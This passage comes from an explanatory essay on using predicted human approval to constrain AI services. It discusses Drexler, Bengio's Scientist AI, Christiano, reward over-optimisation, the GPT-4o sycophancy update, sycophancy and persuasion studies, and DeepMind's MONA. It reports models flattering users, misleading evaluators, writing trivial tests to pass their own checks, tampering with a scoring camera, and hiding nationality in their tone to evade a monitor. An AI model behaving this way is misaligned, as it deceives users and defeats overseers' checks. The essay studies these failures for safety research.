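As a partial remedy, Drexler follows Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, in proposing that services keep their unintended effects small. He adds that a model of approval contains information about which effects people regard as significant. A service that changes little has fewer ways to do unforeseen harm. But it still has to predict its effects to keep them small, and it can't penalise a message to the wrong person if it has no information about who holds the phone. Monitoring is the remaining safeguard,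 and it finds harm only after the harm has begun. That may be enough for a clinic, where the first complaint leads to a correction, but not for irreversible harm.

### Whose approval?

The table's figures describe hospital managers, because a manager is the client. Double-booking would also affect patients, who would have to sit in the crowded waiting room, and staff, who would go home late. Suppose 10 managers, 40 staff and 950 patients have a stake in the clinic, and 60% of the managers, 50% of the staff and 20% of the patients would approve of double-booking.

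If everyone counts equally, approval is about 22%, and the 30% cut-off removes the plan. If each group counts equally, approval is about 43%, and the plan goes to the manager as a question. If the plan has to reach 30% in every group, the patients block it. The predicted reactions are the same in all three cases, so the outcome depends on the rule someone chose for combining them.

None of these rules accounts for how strongly people feel. The patients the clinic might drop could be a small minority with far more at stake than anyone else, and counting heads gives them very little weight. A forecast of 60% may also reflect either the model's uncertainty about what managers think or real disagreement among them. Asking this manager settles what she wants, but it doesn't resolve a dispute between her and her patients.

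Drexler writes that a model meant for broad use must take account of the diversity of human preferences, and of how people approve or disapprove of what others prefer. Many people would disapprove of a clinic for drug users even though they will never visit it, and a model trained on everything people write will learn this. Whether a service should count their disapproval is a moral and political question. Drexler refers to work in psychology, sociology, politics, philosophy and economics, but his chapter on approval models gives no rule for combining people's views.

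Disagreement among people is a smaller problem for bounded tasks. A translation or bookkeeping service affects few people besides its client, and existing law settles many of the remaining conflicts. Disagreement matters more as a task's effects spread, and Drexler acknowledges that the criteria for such tasks may be intractable. The approval model can therefore supply common sense about cruelty and theft, which nearly everyone condemns, but its predictions can't settle how to weigh people's interests when their community hasn't decided.

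### Scientist AI: a predictor that blocks

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, leads a project that uses a predictor mainly as a constraint. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would assist human researchers and serve as a guardrail on agents that others build despite the risks. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing it. The guardrail predicts whether an action would cause a specified harm, whereas Drexler's model predicts whether people would object.

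The project's main result of 2026 is a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) impose two unusual conditions on training. One is that most text enters the data as a record that a particular source made a claim, and the predictor separately assigns a probability to the claim being true. The columnist's verdict on the man and his sister would enter as something that she wrote. The predictor would try to explain why she wrote it, without learning to imitate her writing or share her aims. Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that the predictor would arrive at the truth about contested moral claims.

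Their other condition is that training must never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Developers may not even choose between two versions by how well each turned out in practice. They may record later events, but only as ordinary data for a future training run. A predictor trained this way has no incentive to give answers that change the world in some preferred direction.

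This condition is stricter than Drexler's process, in which services improve through feedback from use. Developers may gather patients' complaints as further evidence of what people disapprove of, but they may not keep whichever approval model left the clients happiest, because a model can make clients happy by approving whatever they propose. Drexler's argument that a predictor is safer than an agent seems to depend on a rule like this, since the feedback could otherwise gradually train the predictor to influence people.

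The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of harm. If the threshold is 1, the guardrail withholds an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, because the log-odds increase by about 2.3. It releases an answer that raises the probability from 10% to 20%, because the log-odds increase by only about 0.8, even though this answer adds far more risk in absolute terms. Designers can set a lower threshold, but the measure would still give more weight to multiplying a small risk than to a larger absolute increase in a risk that is already substantial.

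Small increases can also accumulate. If the threshold is 0.1 and thirty answers each add 0.09, every answer passes. If the increases add up, a risk of 0.1% becomes one of about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate limit on the whole course of deployment, and say developers must check or assume that the guardrail stays within it. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, an assumption that often fails in a hospital.

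The safety argument concerns harms that would take many coordinated errors. For example, if the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, harming a large number of initially healthy users would require it to pass a long series of harmful replies as safe, in many different conversations. Most inaccurate predictors make scattered errors that serve no such plan. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of error before training begins, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply this share. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most

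*C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines of algebra if *C* is bounded. Showing that both numbers are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that *R* is small because coordinated errors are rare, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards harm. Testers could refute the claim about *R* by finding many dangerous predictors at the same level of error, but failing to find them would not prove it.

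The argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions among several predictors. An honest predictor that lacks the relevant data would let the reminder texts through, just as Drexler's approval model would. Disagreement among people is also still a problem, because the designers must define harm. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult normative question and leave it for people to decide. They let the predictor consider several readings of the designers' words, so that a dangerous reading counts towards withholding an answer.

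LawZero still has to show that the design works at scale. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so the predictor has to keep pace with the most capable commercial systems. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would contribute up to 300 million Canadian dollars, partly for computing. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

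### Approval-directed agents: taking the highest-rated action

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives approval a larger role. His approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of. In an essay on Arbital, a website for explanations of technical ideas, he groups it with systems that do what the user would tell them or prefer them to do at each step. None of these systems pursues a distant outcome of its own. An approval-directed agent playing chess could castle because castling looks best to the user, without itself aiming to win.

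This differs from choosing the plan the most managers would accept. Nearly all managers would tolerate reminders, but this manager might rate double-booking higher because it saves twice as many slots. The agent needs her rating of each action, but she can supply only a few. Drexler suggests that a general approval model could help such an agent interpret those few ratings and extend them to unfamiliar situations.

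Christiano expects the design to tolerate errors. An agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that its user would not approve of being killed. If it roughly understands what she wants, it will ask her what to do and avoid manipulating her, and her answers will correct the remaining errors. He compares the behaviours that are good enough to a huge crater around the right one, and developers only have to land somewhere inside it.

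The drawback is that the agent has only as much foresight as its user. If she can't see how an action helps her, the agent doesn't take it, however good the action is. Christiano proposes making the user wiser. She can consult other agents of the same kind or delegate to people she trusts, and she may take days to evaluate a decision that the agent reached in seconds. He thinks this can work as long as her ability doesn't fall too far behind the agent's, and he offers it as a transitional arrangement.

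According to Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a system predicting a human might generalise badly. It might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, get the utilities slightly wrong, and kill its users because it calculated that doing so had the highest expected utility. Christiano replied that any person would see this as a comically bad prediction of what the users would approve of, and that a capable predictor should at least notice that it was uncertain.

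Ryan Carey raised a different objection in the comments on the same Arbital page. He agreed that actions close to the good ones might also be good if the agent draws them from the range of things people normally do. But an agent that optimises searches outside that range for the highest rating, and may find an extreme action that the model rates highly by mistake. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky doesn't answer this objection, because a model can predict people's reactions to ordinary actions very well and still be badly wrong about the one action that a wide search selects. The clinic's software would have little opportunity to find such an error if it could choose only from the three plans in the table, but much more if it could compose any message to any patient and send the one with the highest predicted rating.

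## What goes wrong when a system is optimised for predicted approval?

AI developers already run a version of the search that worried Carey. To turn a raw language model into an assistant, they collect pairs of answers and ask people which in each pair is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. Then they gradually adjust the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), partly realises Drexler's idea, because the reward model learns to predict human approval and scores answers even to requests for which nobody wrote a rule.

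Drexler wanted his approval model to learn from the whole written record of how people react to one another's conduct. Reward models instead learn from verdicts on pieces of text, and companies often collect these verdicts from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each.

The bigger difference is that Drexler wanted the prediction used mostly as a separate check on proposed plans, whereas in RLHF it is the training target. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training produces more answers of that kind.

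*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that can differ: an answer's real quality, which careful experts with unlimited time could establish; the rating an ordinary person gives it in a few minutes; and the score the reward model predicts. Optimisation can exploit the gap between the score and the rating, or between the rating and the real quality. A better reward model closes only the first of these gaps.

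### How much of the winner's lead is error?

Suppose the clinic's software drafts reminder messages and sends whichever the reward model scores highest. The drafts' true values average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The reward model's score equals the true value plus an independent error, which averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 10. The true values and the errors are both normally distributed.

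A draft can reach the top of the list by being good or by being lucky, and the winner is usually a bit of both. If *X* is the true value, *Z* the error and *s* the score, the expected true value of a draft with score *s* is

E[*X*] + (*s* − E[*X*]) × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)).

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so a draft that scores 90 has an expected true value of 70, and half of its 40-point lead over the average is error. If better training halved the standard deviation of the error to 5, the fraction would rise to 0.8 and the expected value to 82.

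This overestimate is disappointing but harmless, because searching harder still finds better drafts. The highest-scoring of 10 drafts has an expected true value of about 61, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 73, although the score exaggerates the value of the second by more. If all errors were like this, developers could optimise for predicted approval as hard as they liked and then lower their estimate of the result's value.

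Suppose that one draft in a thousand threatens patients, for example by telling them they will die if they miss the appointment. Such a draft has a true value of 10. The reward model's training data included no messages like it, and the model scores it at 120, perhaps because it sounds caring and urgent.

| Drafts searched | Winner's true value without threats | Chance that a threat wins | Expected true value with threats |
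|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61 | 1% | 60 |
| 100 | 68 | 10% | 62 |
| 1,000 | 73 | 63% | 33 |

The reward model is the same in every row. A developer who tested it on 100 typical drafts would have a 90% chance of seeing no threats, and would conclude that the model was fairly accurate. That would be true for typical drafts, but a search for the highest score returns an atypical one.

### The curves of 2022

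Real reward models show the same rise and fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

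They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, like the clinic's software. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With *R* for the gold score, measured from a starting value of zero, the curves that fitted best were

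*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the distribution of answers from its starting point, and is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α is the initial benefit of optimising, and β is the rate at which that benefit wears off. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data, and both differ between the two methods. The logarithm is natural.

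The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, with a gold score of 1. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence *d*² is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* = 2 corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers. Choosing among about 22,000 raises *d* to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75. At *d* = 4, or about 24 million answers, the gold score is back to zero. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, that is *d* ≈ 2.7, with a gold score of about 1.36.

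Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to the two kinds of error in the clinic example. Ordinary noise lowers α, because part of every gain in the proxy score is luck. They think β comes mostly from answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

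Some of the results are encouraging for anyone building an approval model. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, since the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance for both. But the usual precaution, a penalty on moving far from the starting model, acted only like early stopping and did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance.

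They also calculated the effect of retraining the proxy on fresh judgements during optimisation. Under reinforcement learning, splitting the distance into *k* equal stages, with a new proxy for each, adds β*d* log *k* to the gold score. With the invented values above, four stages would raise the score at *d* ≈ 2.7 from 1.36 to about 3.2. Drexler's plan to keep adding misjudged cases to the training data should bring this kind of benefit. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of stages.

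The gold model in this experiment is itself a reward model, so the curves show only the gap between score and rating. Gao and colleagues say that the mismatch between people's labels and what people really want is another source of over-optimisation, which their set-up leaves out. They also thought that a system able to manipulate its reward model on purpose might not follow these curves, but that the models of 2022 were too weak for such manipulation.

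Later methods skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise in much the same way. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, a suspected cause, did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. So the problem comes from optimising for a limited sample of judgements, whether or not a separate reward model is trained on them.

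### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The gap between what people rate highly and what is good for them drew public attention in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

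OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover such things as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had given the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

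Before release, the update generally did well in automated tests of behaviour. People also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. No test required for release measured sycophancy, though OpenAI researchers were working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the update.

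The A/B test was a poor check because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward signal. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on thumbs-up will flatter them, and it will also do well in a test of whether users like it. The expert testers instead checked whether the model behaved as OpenAI's written principles required. Their check was the only one that found the problem, but they had no power to stop the release.

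OpenAI has since said that it will treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some versions early. The evidence here is a company's account of its own mistake, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes. Still, the failure occurred in a widely used product, and nobody had designed the training to cause it.

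### People prefer the flattering answer

Sycophancy persisted after that update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deception or something illegal. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict and to repair it.

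An earlier version of the work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), describes an experiment in which participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. They rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The more accurately a reward model predicted their ratings, the more it would favour the answers that harmed them.

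How much sycophancy a study finds depends on what it counts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three measures. The first is how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back, tested on 500 mathematical and 500 medical questions. The second is how often it agrees with users' opinions on philosophy, politics and language technology. The third, called ELEPHANT, covers social sycophancy, which means comforting the user, avoiding direct guidance and accepting a doubtful premise. The opinion measure treats all agreement as sycophantic, even when the model agrees on the merits. Newer tests are designed to correct for this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes one, SycoDrift, that labels each of the user's claims by whether it is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is, so that a grader can tell deserved agreement from flattery.

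For Drexler's proposal, the comparison with people in Cheng and colleagues' study may matter more than the size of the effect. People were less ready than the AI models to endorse what users had done, so a model could learn to predict human disapproval of this conduct. In Drexler's terms, the columnist would still tell the man that he had treated his sister badly, even if the man gave a flattering answer five stars. An approval model trained on the judgements of uninvolved people might catch flattering answers that a model trained on the client's own satisfaction would reward. It would need to be a different model from the one that trained the assistant.

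### Do evaluators become worse at judging?

Wen and colleagues claimed that training on approval had unintentionally made a model better at convincing people of wrong answers, which is more worrying than flattery. They also claimed that people judged the model's work less accurately as a result.

The researchers tested models on two tasks. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a hard problem. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students who knew the programming language to judge the programs. Evaluators had 3 minutes per question or 10 minutes per program to decide whether the model was right, and they earned more for correct decisions. They judged output from the models before and after RLHF without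 knowing which version had produced it.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbots and one trained on people's judgements of arguments in this task. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
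|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more plausible. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

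The result has not held up well. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on the experiment but ended up questioning it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the code had cut the passages to a few hundred tokens, so in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer from the text it was given. The reward model was not given the passage at all. One sign of trouble was that the trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. When a model cannot find the right answer and the judge rewarding it cannot check the answer, training can only make the model sound more convincing.

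When the three repaired these faults and switched to a newer model with room for the whole passage, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up accuracy had gone from roughly 52% to 50%. When they withheld the missing text again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but it did not fall as the reward rose, so even the faulty set-up misleads only under some conditions.

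Their repair covered one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the study with human evaluators. For the programs, they found milder truncation, affecting about a third of the problems, and did not rerun the training. In a reply that appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen's team says that truncation is common in popular training software, and that it withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The team stands by its claim but accepts that what counts as unintended is debatable.

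The figures in the table are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Training on approval improved the work when the judge had the means to check it, and where it failed to do so, the judge's ignorance seems to have caused much of the damage. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial products. This reliance on checking is a difficulty for a theory of superintelligent services, because people will often lack the time or knowledge to check what such services produce.

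### MONA: approval one step at a time

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a training method that comes close to Drexler's bounded tasks and gives Christiano's approval-directed agents a form that developers can train. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) notes that a system can cheat in one step, for example by giving a flattering answer, or across several, for example by tampering with the way a result will be scored and then collecting the score. People find multi-step schemes harder to spot because each step may look innocent.

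Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. At step *i*, the system learns to choose the action that maximises

*r*(*i*) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

So a step that earns nothing now becomes worth taking if it sets up a large reward later, whether or not anyone understands why it works. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

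*r*ᴵ(*i*) + *r*ᴬ(*i*).

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the task's prospects. The system can still follow a long plan, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer at the time. It gains nothing by preparing a trick that works three steps later, though it still gains by making the present step look better than it is.

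Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three environments. In each they compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning.

- In a programming task, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which it had to get past its own tests. The reward for the tests covered whether they were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by programs that passed them and did not solve the problem. With MONA it earned a lower measured reward and did better on a separate set of good tests.
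- In a lending task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.
- In a small grid world, a simulated agent earned one point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in. An agent that first pushed a block in front of the camera could then score twice.

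In the grid world, the agent loses 0.01 points per step. If the honest route takes 10 steps and blocking the camera takes 30 (both figures are invented), the honest route scores 0.90 and tampering scores 1.70. Ordinary training favours the higher total, so the agent learns to tamper. MONA trains the agent on each move's immediate reward and the overseer's approval, and an overseer sees no use in pushing a block in front of the camera.

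The most troubling result came from the lending task. After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, but its decisions still depended on nationality, which it had learned to encode in its tone. In one example, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one. Changing only the nationality in the applications made the model's score drop sharply, which confirmed the dependence. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change had no effect on it.

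MONA works only if approval does not depend on how things turn out. In a variant of the lending task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The coded tone came back because it produced better decisions by the measure in use. They warn that a prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve the trick. Bengio and colleagues' ban on rewarding a predictor for later outcomes has a similar purpose.

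MONA reduces performance because it stops a system from learning any strategy that nobody understands, whether harmful or brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues mention the 37th move of the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not have found that move, since no overseer would have approved it. In the grid world, they varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Looking further ahead tended to improve performance, especially when the overseer's estimates were poor, but it also made tampering more likely.

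The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for current systems, because developers can mostly detect and correct their cheating. It presents MONA as preparation for much more capable systems. Its language-model tests had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model. The paper also says that MONA does nothing about cheating within one step, including sycophancy. Developers must keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small that is when the system is far more capable than its overseer.

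### What this means for approval as a constraint

Most of this evidence concerns systems that maximise predicted approval. If a service instead uses predicted approval as a constraint, a plan only has to score above a threshold. Scoring higher than that gives the plan no further advantage, so the search is not directed towards plans that the model overrates.

The service may still find harmful plans that the approval model wrongly passes. Suppose a tenth of the plans it considers are harmful, and the model passes 1% of these and 90% of the harmless ones. Then one plan in a thousand is both harmful and passed. If harmful plans do no better at the task than harmless ones, the service ends up choosing a harmful plan about 0.12% of the time, however many plans it considers. But if harmful plans do best, as when striking patients off fills the most slots, the service will choose one whenever any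 pass. The chance of this is 1% with 10 plans, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. The odds were the same for the threatening reminders, where the service was optimising for approval itself.

So a constraint protects well against errors unrelated to the task, but poorly against errors that help with it. Gao and colleagues measured their curves for a system that pushes the score ever higher, so the curves don't apply directly to a constraint. Their explanation for the decline does apply, because a service that searches widely for results will also reach plans unlike those the approval model learned from.

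A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If another model also passes 1% of harmful plans, independently of the first, the chance of a harmful choice among 1,000 plans falls from 63% to about 1%. If the second model learned from the same judgements and makes the same mistakes, the chance stays at 63%. The GPT-4o update shows this risk, because OpenAI checked a model trained partly on users' approval by asking whether users approved. If Wen and colleagues' result held for ordinary training, it would be evidence against using human reviewers as the second check. After the failed replication, it is mainly evidence against using reviewers who cannot check the facts.

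The lending task is more specific evidence against relying on constraints. Its monitor was meant to stop the model from using nationality, and the monitor's penalty was part of the training reward. The trained model kept using nationality, but the monitor failed to detect this and the penalty stayed near zero. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. When they accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, the model still hid the information, so the monitor may not have caused the hiding.

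An approval model that only blocks plans avoids this danger as long as its verdicts aren't used for training. Drexler's process makes that hard to guarantee, because its shared library of good designs is an obvious source of training data. If developers train the next design service on the plans that passed, they are training it to produce plans that pass, and the approval model is a reward model again. Even a manager who trains nothing, but asks for another plan after each rejection, is searching for one that will pass.

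## Can people stay in control by choosing among an AI system's proposals?

The clinic's manager can refuse any plan the software proposes, but this may give her less control than it suggests, because software that predicted her reactions well enough could word its proposals so that she hardly ever refused. Bostrom had warned that people might become unwitting tools of a question-answering machine, since it affects the world through whoever follows its answers. Drexler agrees that this makes the distinction between an adviser and an agent less clear, so he asks what developers should optimise the advice for.

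### Leaving acceptance out of the objective

Suppose developers optimise an adviser for whatever happens after it gives its advice. That depends partly on whether the client accepts:

expected result = P(accept) × E[result | accept] + P(refuse) × E[result | refuse].

Here P is a probability, E is an expected value, and the upright bar means "given that". The adviser can raise this total by finding a better plan or by making the client more likely to say yes. Drexler's rule is to optimise only

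E[result | accept],

the expected result given that the client accepts.

Suppose a refused plan scores zero because it changes nothing. An honest proposal offers a plan worth 10 points and has a 50% chance of being accepted by the manager, so its expected score is 5. A manipulative proposal offers a plan worth 8 points, hides its drawbacks and has a 90% chance, so its expected score is 7.2. An adviser optimised for expected score would send the manipulative proposal. Drexler's rule leaves out the chance of acceptance and scores the proposals at 10 and 8, so the adviser would send the honest one.

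This problem can arise even if the adviser's interests don't conflict with the manager's. If hiding the better plan's drawbacks would raise its chance of acceptance from 50% to 90%, its overall score would rise from 5 to 9, and the adviser would mislead her for her own good. Drexler expects an adviser optimised for overall results to at least distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks. He doesn't claim the rule is new, but it's neat because it removes a reason to manipulate people without anyone having to define manipulation.

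But it doesn't penalise manipulation. Once the adviser has found the plan worth 10, an honest description and a misleading one both score 10, so which one it sends depends on whatever else has shaped the system. If its developers have also trained it on clients' ratings, it may well send the more flattering one. The developers would need a separate measure of honesty, such as whether the system's forecasts match what later happens.

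Whether a client accepts can also depend on the client's circumstances. Suppose a booking plan is worth 12 points at well-staffed clinics and 4 at short-staffed ones, with equal numbers of each. If every manager accepts, the average result among those who accept is 8. If the adviser rewords the proposal so that 90% of managers at well-staffed clinics accept but only 10% at short-staffed ones do, that average rises to 11.2, while the average gain across all the clinics falls from 8 to 5.6. The adviser has improved its score by discouraging the clients who are hardest to help, as a surgeon can improve his record by turning away difficult cases.

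Drexler argues that the expected value of an outcome given an action doesn't depend on how probable the action is. That holds for a single client whose circumstances the adviser already knows. It can fail when developers train an adviser on the records of many clients, because the records contain results only for clients who accepted a plan. Developers could instead estimate what a plan would achieve for every client who asked for advice, but they would have to predict the results for those who refused without observing them.

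Drexler would rather have the adviser offer several options than one, because no known formula captures people's preferences. He suggests keeping the options that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. A cheap plan that saves few appointments and an expensive one that saves many can both pass. The test removes plainly inferior plans, but it might still leave a clinic with hundreds of schedules. The manager will read perhaps five of them, so whoever picks those five has already made much of the decision.

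Drexler grants that competition is a further difficulty. If developers succeed when their systems' advice is in demand, the most popular adviser may be the most seductive one, just as false news can attract more attention than true news. In *Role Architectures* (2023), he adds that nobody has to intend this, since people keep and copy the systems that please them. He compares AI systems to domesticated plants, which include harmful crops like tobacco as well as corn. Even if two suppliers both followed the conditional rule in training, clients would still keep whichever adviser happened to be more appealing.

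### How well AI systems can persuade

Current AI systems show how much an adviser could gain by aiming to get its proposals accepted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which people or AI models tried to persuade 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

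| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
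| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |

The AI models beat every group of human persuaders, by between 4.1 and 8.2 points. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24–34% across the human groups. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

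In the fourth experiment, AI was also better than people at persuading participants to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the models' advantage in changing opinions to the amount of information they produced. The models replied almost instantly and averaged 294 words a reply, while the debaters took about 95 seconds and averaged 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted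 persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false.

All these models had instructions to persuade, so the experiments don't test an adviser trained under Drexler's rule. They show how much acceptance such an adviser would give up by ignoring the chances that its proposals will be accepted. They also suggest that manipulation could be hard to recognise, because the models won by supplying many facts and apparent facts, which is also what people want from a good adviser. A filter for threats and flattery would miss this kind of manipulation. Strict limits on the length and pace of proposals might work better, since similar limits removed the models' lead over the debaters. But a short proposal also leaves out things a careful reader would want to know.

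The participants were strangers with little at stake, and they heard only one side. A manager deciding about her own clinic could consult colleagues or a rival adviser. The models' lead was a little smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. By then the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on new donations. This fading is reassuring about long-term beliefs, but less so about a contract signed on the day of the conversation.

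### Dividing a plan among separate systems

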